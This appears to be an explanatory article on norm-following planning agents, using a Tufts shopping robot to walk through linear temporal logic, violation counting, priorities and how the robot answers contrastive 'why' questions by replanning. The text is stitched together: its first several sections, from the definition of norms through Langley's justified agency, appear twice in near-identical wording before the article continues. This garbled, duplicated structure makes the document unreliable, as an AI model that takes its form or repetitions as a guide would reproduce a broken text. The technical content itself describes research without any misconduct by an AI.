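# How rule-following agents explain their decisions in plain language, including answers to counterfactual "why" questions

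## Norms, temporal logic and "why" questions

A rule-following agent is a robot or program that chooses its actions by checking them against explicit rules that its designers wrote in a formal logic. If a person later asks why it acted as it did, the agent can work out an alternative course of action, compare the rules that the actual and alternative courses break, and state the result in English. Researchers in explainable planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that tries to make the choices of planning programs understandable to people, have built several such agents since the late 2010s.

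In an example from Tufts University, a person who wants a pair of glasses and a watch sends a robot to a shop that sells both, and tells it to bring back as much as it can. The robot has enough money for only one. It could take the other without paying, but its rule against stealing is stronger than the instruction. It buys the glasses, and the person asks why it didn't bring the watch. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), the robot replies that it could have left with everything, but only by breaking more important rules. To compute this reply, the robot needs a precise account of the rules, the shop and what the question asks for.

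### Rules, states and trajectories

A norm is a rule that states what an agent must, must not or may do, and that the agent is able to break. In the shop, the ban on stealing is a norm because the robot could walk out with the watch. The robot's budget is not a norm, because the robot cannot spend more money than it has. If the owner asks why the robot did not *buy* everything, it can therefore answer that this was impossible, but if the owner asks why it did not *leave with* everything, it has to refer to rules.

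Many writers define norms socially. Kasenberg and colleagues call them "expected standards of behavior and social interaction", and Malle, Bello and Scheutz argue in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* that robots entering a human community must conform to its norms, because no such community can exist without them. The social definition fits the ban on theft better than it fits "bring back as much as you can", which is one person's order. The robot represents both as formulas and ranks the ban higher.

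A state describes the world at one moment, in as much detail as the designer chooses. Here, it records which items are on the shelf, which the robot is holding, which it has bought, and whether it has left. An action takes the world from one state to the next. The robot can pick up an item, put it down, buy it, or leave. An environment is deterministic if the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. This shop is deterministic, so the robot never drops the glasses by accident. A trajectory is the sequence of states an agent passes through from start to finish, and the robot's actual trajectory has four states.

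| Time step | Action just taken | Holding the glasses | Has bought the glasses | Has left the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none yet | no | no | no |
| 1 | pick up the glasses | yes | no | no |
| 2 | buy the glasses | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | leave | yes | yes | yes |

### Statements about sequences

The statement "The robot is holding the glasses" is true or false of a single row of that table, but the robot's rules concern the whole trip, so its designers need a logic of sequences. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about programs, adds four operators to the ordinary connectives, such as ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and". *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) defines the operators as follows; the examples come from the shop.

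- **G φ** ("always"): φ is true now and at every later step. The formula G ¬(leftStore ∧ holding(watch) ∧ ¬bought(watch)) forbids the robot ever to be outside the store with a watch it has not bought.
- **F φ** ("eventually"): φ is true now or at some later step. F (leftStore ∧ holding(glasses)) sets the goal of getting out of the store with the glasses in hand.
- **X φ** ("next"): φ is true at the next step. At step 0, X holding(glasses) is true, because the robot's first action is to pick the glasses up.
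- **φ U ψ** ("until"): φ stays true until ψ becomes true. ¬leftStore U bought(glasses) requires the robot to stay in the store until it has bought the glasses.

The trajectory in the table satisfies all four formulas. If the robot had also pocketed the watch, the trajectory would have violated the first formula but still satisfied the other three. G and F can each be defined in terms of the other, because "always not φ" means the same as "not eventually φ". We can therefore read the shoplifting rule either as a duty that lasts the whole trip or as a single event that must never occur, and English speakers nearly always choose the second reading.

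Once the robot is outside with the glasses, it has met the F goal, and nothing that happens later can undo that. A single theft breaks the G rule for good, but the robot cannot be sure it has kept the rule until the trip is over. LTL formulas describe endless sequences, and shopping trips end, so Kasenberg and colleagues allow only formulas that a finite stretch of behaviour can settle in one of these two ways. This excludes rules such as GF φ, which requires φ to happen infinitely often. The shopping robot uses an extension of LTL called violation enumeration language (VEL), which can refer to objects and count how many of them the robot breaks a rule for.

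### What the owner may be asking

"What did you do?" and "What rules did you break?" are factual questions. The robot can answer them just by checking its actual trajectory against its list of rules. In the shop, it broke one rule by leaving without the watch.

"Why" questions are harder because they usually contain a comparison. A contrastive question has the form "why X rather than Y?". Philosophers, following Peter Lipton, call X (what happened) the fact and Y (the questioner's alternative) the foil. The foil often goes unspoken. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, retells Alan Garfinkel's story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly told a journalist that he robbed banks because "that's where the money is". That answers why he robbed banks rather than something else, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed at all.

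The owner's question about the watch is ambiguous in the same way. If it means "why the glasses rather than the watch?", the answer is that neither choice was better, because buying the watch instead would not have broken a more important rule. If it means "why the glasses alone rather than both?", the answer is the ban on stealing. Both questions are about the same fact but with different foils, so a robot that picks the wrong foil will give a true answer to a question its owner did not ask.

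Philosophers have disputed whether contrastive questions are a separate kind of question. Dennis Temple argued that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?". Lipton replied that the second question calls for a full account of P and another of not-Q, whereas someone asking the first wants only what makes the difference between P and Q. Miller gives the example of a program that labels a picture as a crow. Someone who asks "why a crow rather than a magpie?" already knows that it is a bird, so listing beak, wings and feathers is useless, and mentioning the magpie's white colouring is enough. A robot can likewise leave out the opening hours and the working of its gripper, which are the same whether it steals or not. Miller (2017) reports in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that most writers in this area think every "why" question has a foil, spoken or not, but Jeroen Van Bouwel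 and Erik Weber hold that some, typically those asked out of curiosity, have none.

A counterfactual question asks about something the agent did not do, such as "How would you have left with everything?" or "What rules would you have broken?". *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) uses "counterfactual explanation" more narrowly, only for an account of which past events would have brought the foil about. In the shop, such an account would mention the robot having more money. In the counterfactual questions that the shopping robot answers, the amount of money stays the same and only the robot's behaviour changes.

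In *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) let the owner ask hypothetical questions about what the robot would have done under different rules. For example, the owner can say "Suppose you didn't have to leave the store while holding everything". The robot would then have left with nothing and broken no rule, so the owner learns that the order to fetch things was its only reason to buy anything. If the owner then says "make it so", the robot adopts the change permanently.

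To answer a contrastive question, the robot has to compute a counterfactual. A foil such as "leaving with everything" is an outcome the robot could have reached in several ways: by stealing both items, or by paying for either one and stealing the other. Before it can compare the foil with what it did, it has to settle on one complete course of action, called a counterfactual trajectory. Kasenberg and colleagues have it look for the trajectory that makes the foil true and otherwise keeps the rules as well as possible. This makes the comparison fair, because a version of the foil that broke more rules than necessary would make almost any conduct look good. If even the best version breaks a more important rule than the real trajectory did, the robot's reason also holds against every other version.

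A single counterfactual trajectory is enough only because the shop is deterministic. If picking up the watch sometimes set off an alarm, the question "what would have happened?" would have more than one answer. Kasenberg and colleagues leave open how an agent should choose among those answers or explain an outcome that came from bad luck.

### Explanation, justification and justified agency

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* describes justifications as explaining both why an agent acted and which norms and values its action upheld. On this usage, a justification is a richer kind of explanation. If the robot says, "I had money for only one item," it gives an explanation, because it states a cause. "Taking the watch would have been stealing, and I must not steal" is a justification because it names a norm that the robot upheld.

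Other writers use "justification" more loosely. Miller adopts a definition on which a justification is an account of why a decision is good, but not necessarily of how anyone arrived at it. Philosophers have long discussed the difference between the two usages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates the reasons that favour an action from the reasons for which a person acts, and gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but a corrupt minister may introduce it to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. She could then defend the tax in public with a sound argument that played no part in her decision. A machine can do the same without any corrupt intent if one component chooses the action and an unconnected one composes a good argument for it.

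Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, defines three abilities. A system has explainable agency if it can give the reasons for its activities on request, and normative agency if it follows the norms of its society as far as possible, whether these are laws, military orders, customs or moral tenets. It has justified agency if it "follows society's norms and explains its activities in those terms". His main example is a driver who takes a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, running red lights and at one point driving along the pavement. The driver breaks serious norms but defends this by a more important one, explaining afterwards that saving the friend's life came before the traffic laws.

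Langley accepts only explanations that give real insight into why the agent acted, not plausible stories made up afterwards. He therefore excludes agents whose behaviour comes from opaque policies learned from large training sets. In *Normative Narrator*, Neufeld and van Berkel (2026) try to get around this exclusion. They leave the learning agent as it is, attach a separate logical module that blocks or penalises actions that violate norms, and base the explanations on that module. The module can be used to explain the limits on the agent's choice, but the agent's preferences within those limits still come from training.

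Langley imagines an agent that records the alternatives as it weighs them and looks them up when someone asks. The shopping robot instead constructs its counterfactual trajectory only after the question. I don't think this makes its answer the kind of storytelling that Langley rejects, because the robot compares the two trajectories by the same rules, in the same order of importance, that it used to choose its action.

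## Norms, temporal logic and "why" questions

A rule-following agent is a robot or program that chooses its actions by checking them against explicit rules, which its designers have written in a formal logic. When a person later asks why the agent acted as it did, it can use the same rules to explain. It works out another course of action, compares the rules that each course breaks, and states the result in English. Researchers in explainable planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that tries to make planning programs' choices understandable to people, have built several such agents since the late 2010s.

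In an example from Tufts University, a person sends a robot to a shop that sells a pair of glasses and a watch. The person wants both and has told the robot to bring back as much as it can, but it has money for only one. It could take the other without paying, but it also has a rule against stealing, which takes priority over that instruction. The robot buys the glasses and leaves, and its owner asks why it didn't bring back the watch. In the version in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), the robot replies that it could have left with everything, but only by breaking more important rules. Computing this one-sentence reply requires a precise account of the rules, the shop and what the owner is asking.

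### Rules, states and trajectories

A norm is a rule that states what an agent must, must not or may do, and that the agent is able to break. In the shop, the ban on stealing is a norm because the robot could walk out with the watch without paying. The robot's budget is not a norm, because the robot cannot spend more money than it has. If the owner asks why the robot did not *buy* everything, it can reply that this was impossible, but to explain why it did not *leave with* everything, it has to refer to the rules.

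Many writers define norms socially. Kasenberg and colleagues call them "expected standards of behavior and social interaction", and Malle, Bello and Scheutz, in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, argue that robots entering a human community must conform to its norms because no such community can exist without them. This social definition fits the ban on theft better than it fits "bring back as much as you can", which is one person's order. The robot represents both in the same way, as formulas, but ranks the ban higher.

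A state describes the world at one moment, in as much detail as the designer chooses. Here, it records which items are on the shelf, which the robot is holding, which it has bought, and whether it has left. An action takes the world from one state to the next, and the robot can pick an item up, put it down, buy it, or leave. The environment is deterministic if the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. This shop is deterministic, so the robot never drops the glasses by accident. A trajectory is the sequence of states an agent passes through from start to finish. The robot's actual trip has four states.

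| Time step | Action just taken | Holding the glasses | Has bought the glasses | Has left the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none yet | no | no | no |
| 1 | pick up the glasses | yes | no | no |
| 2 | buy the glasses | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | leave | yes | yes | yes |

### Statements about sequences

"The robot is holding the glasses" is true or false of a single row of that table. The robot's rules concern the whole trip, so its designers need a logic of sequences to express them. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about programs, adds four operators to the ordinary connectives, such as ¬ ("not") and ∧ ("and"). *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) defines these operators as follows; the examples come from the shop.

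- G φ ("always"): φ is true now and at every later step. The formula G ¬(leftStore ∧ holding(watch) ∧ ¬bought(watch)) forbids the robot ever to be outside the store with a watch it has not bought.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ is true now or at some later step. F (leftStore ∧ holding(glasses)) sets the goal of getting out of the store with the glasses in hand.
- X φ ("next"): φ is true at the next step. At step 0, X holding(glasses) is true, because the robot's first action is to pick the glasses up.
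- φ U ψ ("until"): φ stays true until ψ becomes true. ¬leftStore U bought(glasses) requires the robot to stay in the store until it has bought the glasses.

The trajectory in the table satisfies all four formulas. If the robot had also pocketed the watch, the trajectory would have failed the G formula but could still have satisfied the other three. G and F can each be defined using the other, because "always not φ" means the same as "not eventually φ". So one can read the shoplifting rule either as a duty that lasts the whole trip or as a single event that must never occur.

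Once the robot is outside with the glasses, it has met the F goal, and nothing that happens later can change that. A single theft, however, permanently breaks a G rule, and the robot cannot be sure it has kept the rule until the trip is over. LTL formulas describe endless sequences, but shopping trips end, so Kasenberg and colleagues admit only formulas that a finite stretch of behaviour can permanently satisfy or permanently violate. They exclude rules such as GF φ, which requires φ to happen infinitely often. The shopping robot uses violation enumeration language (VEL), an extension of LTL that can refer to objects and count how many of them the robot breaks a rule for.

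### What the owner may be asking

"What did you do?" and "What rules did you break?" are factual questions. To answer them, the robot only needs to check its real trajectory against its list of rules. In the shop, it broke one rule by leaving without the watch.

"Why" questions are harder because they usually contain a comparison. A contrastive question has the form "why X rather than Y?". Philosophers, following Peter Lipton, call what happened (X) the fact and the alternative the questioner compares it with (Y) the foil. Questioners often leave the foil unstated. In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller (2018) retells Alan Garfinkel's story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly told a journalist that he robbed banks because "that's where the money is". That answers why he robbed banks rather than something else, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed at all.

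The owner's question about the watch is ambiguous in the same way. If it means "why the glasses rather than the watch?", the answer is that neither choice was better, because buying the watch instead would not have broken a more important rule. If it means "why the glasses alone rather than both?", the answer is the ban on stealing. Both readings concern the same fact, but a robot that picks the wrong foil will give a true answer to a question its owner did not ask.

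Philosophers have disputed whether contrastive questions are a separate kind. Dennis Temple argued that "why P rather than Q?" is just the plain question "why P and not Q?". Lipton replied that answering the plain version requires a full account of P and another of not-Q, whereas the person asking wants only what makes the difference between them. Miller illustrates this with a program that labels a picture as a crow. Someone who asks "why a crow rather than a magpie?" already knows that it is a bird, so listing its beak, wings and feathers is useless, and mentioning the magpie's white colouring is enough. A robot can likewise leave out the opening hours and the working of its gripper, which are the same whether it steals or not. Miller (2017) reports in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that most writers in this area think every "why" question has a foil, spoken or not, but Jeroen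 Van Bouwel and Erik Weber hold that some, typically those asked out of curiosity, have none.

A counterfactual question asks directly about something the agent did not do, such as "How would you have left with everything?" or "What rules would you have broken?" *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) uses "counterfactual" differently. Its "counterfactual explanation" is an account of which past events would have brought the foil about. For the shopping robot, that would include having more money, whereas the counterfactual questions the robot answers keep its money the same and change only its behaviour.

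In a hypothetical question, the owner instead supposes a different rule and asks what the robot would have done. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "Suppose you didn't have to leave the store while holding everything". The robot would have walked out with nothing, without breaking any rule. The owner learns from this that the order to fetch things was the robot's only reason to buy anything. If the owner then says "make it so", the robot adopts the change permanently.

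To answer a contrastive question, the robot has to compute a counterfactual. A foil such as "leaving with everything" is an outcome the robot could have reached by stealing both items, or by paying for either one and stealing the other. The robot therefore has to choose one complete course of action, a counterfactual trajectory, to compare with what it did. Kasenberg and colleagues have it look for the trajectory that makes the foil true and otherwise keeps the rules as well as possible. This makes the comparison fair, because almost any conduct would look good next to a needlessly bad version of the foil. If even the best version breaks a more important rule than the real trajectory did, the robot has a reason that holds against every other version too.

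A single counterfactual trajectory is enough only because the shop is deterministic. If picking up the watch sometimes set off an alarm, the question "what would have happened?" would have many possible answers. Kasenberg and colleagues leave open how an agent should explain a bad outcome that came from chance.

### Explanation, justification and justified agency

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* describes a justification as an explanation of both why an agent acted and which norms and values its action upheld. If the robot says, "I had money for only one item," it explains its action by giving only a cause. If it says, "Taking the watch would have been stealing, and I must not steal," it gives a justification, because it also names a norm that it upheld.

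Other writers use "justification" more loosely. Miller adopts a definition in which a justification explains why a decision is good, but does not necessarily describe how anyone reached it. The difference between the two usages is familiar in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes the reasons that favour an action from the reasons for which a person acts, and gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but a corrupt minister may introduce it to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. She could then defend the tax in public with a sound argument that played no part in her decision. The same can happen in a machine, without any corrupt intent, if one component chooses the action and an unconnected one writes the defence.

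Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, defines three abilities. A system has explainable agency if it can give the reasons for its activities on request, and normative agency if it follows the norms of its society as far as possible, whether these are laws, military orders, customs or moral tenets. It has justified agency if it "follows society's norms and explains its activities in those terms". His main example is a driver who takes a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, running red lights and at one point driving along the pavement. Afterwards the driver justifies breaking these serious norms by explaining that a life was in danger and that saving it mattered more than obeying the traffic laws.

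Langley accepts only explanations that give real insight into why the agent acted, not plausible stories after the fact, so he excludes agents whose behaviour comes from opaque policies learned from large training sets. *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) tries to get around this exclusion by adding a separate logical module to a learning agent. The module blocks or penalises actions that violate norms, and it provides the basis for the explanations. The logic can explain the limits on the agent's choice, but the agent's preferences within those limits still come from training.

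Langley imagines an agent that records the alternatives as it weighs them and looks them up when someone asks. The shopping robot constructs its counterfactual trajectory only after the question. Its explanation is still not the storytelling that Langley rejects, because the robot compares that trajectory with its actual one by the same rules, in the same order of importance, that it used to choose its action.

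Langley also hypothesised that any system with explainable and normative agency will have justified agency too, with no extra machinery. He reasons that an agent can treat norms as a kind of goal, so whatever lets it explain its choices by goals should let it explain them by norms. He insists that this does not follow from the definitions, since norms may need richer explanations than goals do. The shopping robot, which Kasenberg and colleagues present as a working version of his definition, slightly supports the hypothesis, because one procedure handles both the order to fetch things and the ban on theft. But the robot is an easy case, with only two rules in a fixed order. It does not deal with norms whose importance varies with the situation, or with mitigating factors that make a violation more acceptable, both of which Langley lists among the unsolved problems.

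### Three tests for an answer

An answer can fail at three separate points, and success at one is no evidence of success at the others.

An explanation has to give the actual reason for the decision. Suppose the robot had left the watch behind because of a fault that ends every trip after one purchase. "Taking it would have been stealing" could still justify leaving the watch, but it would be false as an account of why the robot did so. The shopping robot avoids this problem only as long as it really did choose by its rules, and chose well. Kasenberg and colleagues assume that it acts optimally, so their system never considers the case in which the counterfactual trajectory turns out better than the real one.

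The English must also match the logic. "Why didn't you buy anything?" has a false premise, since the robot bought the glasses, while the answer to "Why didn't you buy everything?" is that it could not afford to. The questions differ by a single word, which corresponds to a different quantifier in the logic. A program that confused them, either when reading the question or when wording the reply, would give a wrong answer even if its computation was correct, and a listener who had not seen the formulas might never notice.

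Finally, an explanation must help the listener understand the agent or know how far to trust it. Miller argues that the experts who understand a system best are badly placed to judge what helps lay users, so designers cannot settle this by introspection. A listener's satisfaction also doesn't show that an answer is true. Miller points out that when the aim of an explanation is to win trust, a persuasive account may serve better than an accurate one. In a user study by Kasenberg and colleagues, people rated the robot's dialogues against two simpler versions. All three used the same explanation algorithm and differed mainly in wording, so Kasenberg and colleagues warn that the good ratings do not support the algorithm itself.

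## The shopping robot: how it chooses and how it answers "why"

The shopping robot uses the same planning program to choose its actions and to answer "why" questions. Before the trip, the planner looks for the plan that best follows the robot's rules. When the owner later asks a "why" question, the robot runs the planner again with a requirement taken from the question added, and compares the resulting plan with what it did. How much the robot can explain therefore depends on how the planner represents rules and adds up violations.

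### Counting violations

Apart from small differences of notation, Kasenberg and colleagues give the robot these two VEL rules, a ban on shoplifting and an order to leave with as many things as possible:

- ⟨o⟩. G ¬(leftStore ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))
- ⟨o⟩. F (leftStore ∧ holding(o))

The variable o stands for an item in the shop. Logic normally has two ways to introduce a variable: "for all" (∀) makes a claim about every item, and "exists" (∃) claims that at least one item fits. VEL allows both and adds a third, the counted variable, marked by angle brackets. A binding replaces the variable with a particular object, so each rule here has two bindings, one for the glasses and one for the watch. The violation cost of a trajectory is the number of bindings for which it breaks the rule. If a rule had two counted variables, such as a ban on hitting any person with any object, each binding would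 be a pair of one person and one object.

Counting gives the robot credit for doing part of a job. If the order to fetch things began with "for all" instead, the robot would break it by coming home with anything less than both items. Since it can afford only one, buying the glasses would be no better than buying nothing. If the theft ban began with "for all", stealing one item would break the rule completely, and the robot could then steal the rest without breaking it any further.

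For a known set of objects, any rule written in VEL can also be written in LTL, but VEL saves the designer a lot of writing. The program translates "for all" into a long "and", and "exists" into a long "or". It replaces a rule that has a counted variable with one copy for each object, and the copies are all equally important. The robot's two rules therefore become four LTL formulas.

### Priorities and weights

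Each rule has a whole-number priority and a weight. The theft ban has priority 1 and the order to fetch things has priority 0. The planner compares two trajectories by their violations at the highest priority, and compares them at a lower priority only if they tie. So no number of missing items can justify a theft. *Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021), a later account of the same system, illustrates this with a party guest who is bad at names. The guest may not kill another guest to avoid having to remember their name, however many times the forgetful guest might forget it.

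The planner can trade off rules of equal priority. It multiplies the number of violations of each rule by the rule's weight, adds up the results and prefers the smaller sum. In the shop, both rules have a weight of 1, but the weights make no difference because the rules have different priorities. If the owner wanted the glasses more than the watch, the designer could write a separate fetching rule for each item and give the glasses rule a larger weight.

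A designer could avoid using priorities by giving the theft ban a weight greater than the combined weight of all the rules below it. Kasenberg and colleagues point out that this is hard when violations are counted per object, because the designer may not know how many objects the robot will meet. They also want to keep rules the robot must not trade away, such as moral norms, visibly separate from rules that compete with each other.

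Two numbers are enough to describe how badly any trip breaks these two rules: the number of items stolen, then the number of items missing. Here are the possible outcomes, from best to worst.

| Trip | Cost (theft, items missing) |
|---|---|
| Buy the glasses, leave the watch (the actual trip) | (0,1) |
| Buy the watch, leave the glasses | (0,1) |
| Leave with nothing | (0,2) |
| Buy the watch, steal the glasses | (1,0) |
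| Buy the glasses, steal the watch | (1,0) |
| Steal one item, leave the other | (1,1) |
| Steal both items | (2,0) |

Buying both would cost (0,0), but the robot doesn't have the money. The first two trips share the best possible cost.

### From formulas to a plan

A person can list seven outcomes by hand, but a planner needs a method that works for any rules and any environment. The main difficulty is that rules concern the whole trip, while a state records only the present. The planner cannot check a rule such as "never put back what you have picked up" from the current state, because a watch on the shelf looks the same whether or not the robot has ever picked it up.

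The planner solves this by building a finite state machine for each formula. Each machine is a simple program with a fixed number of states that reads a trajectory one step at a time. The machine for stealing the watch starts in "no theft so far". If it reads a step where the robot is outside with an unpaid watch, it moves to "theft" and stays there. The machine for fetching the watch starts in "not fetched" and moves permanently to "fetched" when the robot is outside with the watch in its hand.

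Machines like these work only for formulas that a finite stretch of behaviour can definitively violate or satisfy. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) gives the standard definitions. A finite sequence is a bad prefix for a formula if every continuation violates the formula, and a good prefix if every continuation satisfies it. A formula is safe if every sequence that violates it has a bad prefix, and co-safe if every sequence that satisfies it has a good prefix. The theft ban is safe, and the order to fetch things is co-safe.

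The 2020 paper by Kasenberg and colleagues swaps these definitions. It calls a formula safe if every trajectory that satisfies it has a good prefix, and co-safe if every trajectory that violates it has a bad prefix. Under that wording, the theft ban would be co-safe. The mistake does not affect the algorithm, because the paper uses both terms in the standard way everywhere else. Arnold and colleagues later define both terms correctly.

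Next, the planner combines the shop and the machines into what the paper calls the product environment. Each state of this environment includes a state of the shop and the current internal states of all four machines, so it contains everything about the past that matters to the rules. The planner adds a point when the robot fetches an item and subtracts one when the robot steals an item, keeping a separate score for each formula. Adding a point for each fetched item ranks trips in the same order as subtracting one for each missing item, so this agrees with the costs in the table.

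The planner finds the best plan with a standard method called value iteration. It starts with a rough estimate of how many points the robot can still collect from each state, then revises each estimate by looking one step ahead. For every available action, it adds the points for that action to the estimate for the state it leads to, and keeps the best total. Each total is a list of scores, so the planner compares totals by priority and weight. Repeating these revisions works backwards from the shop door. This first shows that leaving with a paid item is good, then that paying for a held item is good, and then that picking up an affordable item is good. When the estimates stop changing, the robot can take the best action in each state.

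This produces the trip on which the robot picks up the glasses, buys them and leaves. It could equally have produced the trip with the watch. The rules also allow pointless detours, such as picking up the watch and putting it back, because these break no rule. A designer can prevent them by adding a small penalty for every step and ranking it below all the rules, so that the planner chooses the shortest of the equally good trips. But the robot's explanations cite only rules, so it could not give this penalty as its reason for skipping a detour.

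### From a question to an answer

The robot accepts questions about any property ψ that its designers can state as a safe or co-safe formula. A factual question asks whether ψ is true of the trip. A "why" question asks why the robot acted in such a way as to make ψ true, and Kasenberg and colleagues answer it in up to three steps:

1. Check the premise. If ψ is false of the actual trajectory, the robot says so and stops.
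2. Check whether ψ could have been false. The robot runs the planner with not-ψ as its only rule. If even then no trajectory achieves not-ψ, the robot answers that the alternative was impossible.
3. Otherwise, replan. The robot adds not-ψ to its normal rules, at a priority one level above the highest of them, and runs the planner again. It then compares the rules that the new trajectory breaks with those that the actual one broke.

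In the third step, the extra rule has priority 2, above the theft ban at 1 and the fetching order at 0. No other rule can outweigh it, so the planner is certain to make ψ false, and it will do so in the way that least violates the other rules. The negation of a safe formula is co-safe and vice versa, so a planner that can handle ψ can also handle not-ψ, and the method needs no separate component for explanation.

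The paper's equation for the third step is wrong. It takes the minimum, over trajectories that make ψ false, of how well each one satisfies the rules, which would select the worst alternative. It should take the maximum. With the minimum, if the owner asked about leaving with everything, the robot would compare its trip with stealing both items, at a cost of (2,0), even though it could have got both by stealing only one. The surrounding text describes the best alternative, and the replanning method finds it.

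Arnold and colleagues say that this comparison closely approximates how the robot decides. The planner would have chosen the alternative if it had been better under the rules. But value iteration never compares two particular trips, so the comparison is not a record of the robot's deliberation.

The robot stores the result as an explanation structure with four parts: the type of answer, the formulas that the actual trajectory breaks, the counterfactual trajectory, and the formulas that the counterfactual one breaks. Each broken formula comes with evidence. The robot can then answer follow-up questions such as "How would you have done that?" without planning again.

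### Four questions about one trip

The procedure can end in four ways, because replanning may show that the alternative is worse than the actual trip or just as good. Each of these questions leads to a different ending.

| Question | ψ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Why didn't you buy anything? | ∀x. G ¬bought(x) | ψ is false |
| Why didn't you buy everything? | ∃x. G ¬bought(x) | not-ψ is impossible |
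| Why didn't you leave the store while holding everything? | ∃x. G ¬(leftStore ∧ holding(x)) | best alternative costs (1,0), which is worse than (0,1) |
| Why did you buy the glasses? | F bought(glasses) | best alternative costs (0,1), which is a tie |

The first two answers involve no costs, because there is no second trip to compare. The first ψ is the claim that every item remained unbought, which is false because the robot bought the glasses. The second is the claim that at least one item remained unbought. This is true because the robot did not buy the watch, and the planner finds no trip on which it buys both the watch and the glasses.

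The robot could leave with everything, but only by stealing. The formula that Kasenberg and colleagues print for this question differs from the one in the table. Theirs begins with "for all" but should begin with "exists". As printed, it means that the robot never left the store holding any item. That is false, since the robot left with the glasses, so the procedure would reject the question at the first step. With "exists", ψ means that there is some item the robot never carried out, which is true of the watch. The negation of ψ is the foil the owner has in mind, a trip on which the robot carries out both items. Arnold and colleagues print the correct formula.

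The robot then finds a trip with a violation score of (1,0), compares it with its actual trip's score of (0,1), and replies that leaving with everything would have broken more important rules. If the owner asks how it would have done this, it says that it would have picked up both items, bought the watch and left. In this alternative the robot steals the glasses, which it actually bought, and an owner could reasonably wonder why it would stop paying for them. Buying the glasses and stealing the watch would have had the same score and been closer to what happened, but the planner ranks alternatives only by the rules they break, not by how much they resemble the real trip.

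The answer to the last question is limited in a different way, because the robot had no reason for choosing the glasses. The best trip without the glasses is the one on which it buys the watch, and that trip also scores (0,1). The robot therefore replies that it could have avoided buying the glasses without breaking more important rules. Arnold and colleagues explain that it chooses arbitrarily among actions that lead to equally good results, so the answer reflects the decision accurately, even though it may sound evasive.

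The robot did have a reason to buy something, however, and the tie hides it. To bring it out, the owner has to ask "Why did you buy anything?" The best trip without a purchase is to leave with nothing, which costs (0,2). This is worse than (0,1), so the order to fetch things explains why the robot made a purchase at all. (The robot's stock phrase about "more important rules" would be misleading here, since the alternative breaks the same rule twice instead of once.)

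*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), a paper on another kind of explaining planner, argues that users must be able to ask "why A rather than B?" and criticises the shopping robot for recognising only "why A?" and picking the alternative itself. The criticism is fair about how questions are worded, but an owner who knows how the system works can specify B by putting it into ψ. For example, the owner can ask why the robot did not leave the store having bought the watch and not the glasses. The negation of that ψ allows only trips on which the robot buys the watch alone, so the robot has to use the owner's alternative. Few owners would think of phrasing the question this way.

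### Minimal evidence

For every broken formula, the robot also computes what Kasenberg and colleagues call minimal evidence, the smallest set of facts about particular time steps that proves the violation. They assume a listener who understands the formula perfectly but did not see the trip.

Their example uses a simpler shop with one item, which the robot picks up, buys and takes away. Someone asks whether the robot ever left the store with the item still on the shelf, or F (leftStore ∧ onShelf). To prove that it did not, the robot has to show that at every step, at least one half of the conjunction was false. The following four facts are enough:

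- at step 0, the robot had not left the store;
- at step 1, the item was not on the shelf;
- at step 2, the item was not on the shelf;
- at step 3, the item was not on the shelf.

No smaller set works, because each step needs its own fact, but other sets of the same size do. At both step 1 and step 2, the robot was still inside and the item was already off the shelf, and either fact is enough. With two choices at each of these two steps, there are four equally small proofs.

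By the same reasoning, the paper's evidence for the two-item shop has the wrong time steps. The actual trip takes three actions, so it has states 0 to 3. The alternative takes four actions (pick up the glasses, pick up the watch, buy the watch, leave), so it has states 0 to 4. The robot is outside with the unpaid glasses only at step 4, but the paper puts the theft at step 3. The paper also uses only facts about steps 0, 1 and 2 to prove that the robot doesn't have the watch on the actual trip. The proof also needs step 3, the only step at which the robot is outside.

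Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, develop a general theory of this kind of evidence. They imagine locking some of the facts in a trajectory and letting the others vary. A sufficient reason for a violation is a minimal set of locked facts that makes the violation unavoidable. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of facts to unlock so that the trajectory can satisfy the formula. They prove that every sufficient reason includes at least one fact from every contrastive explanation.

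In the two-item shop, for example, changing one fact, so that the robot is holding the watch at step 3, would satisfy the order to fetch it. Every proof that the robot failed to fetch the watch must therefore mention that it was not holding the watch at step 3, but the printed evidence omits this fact.

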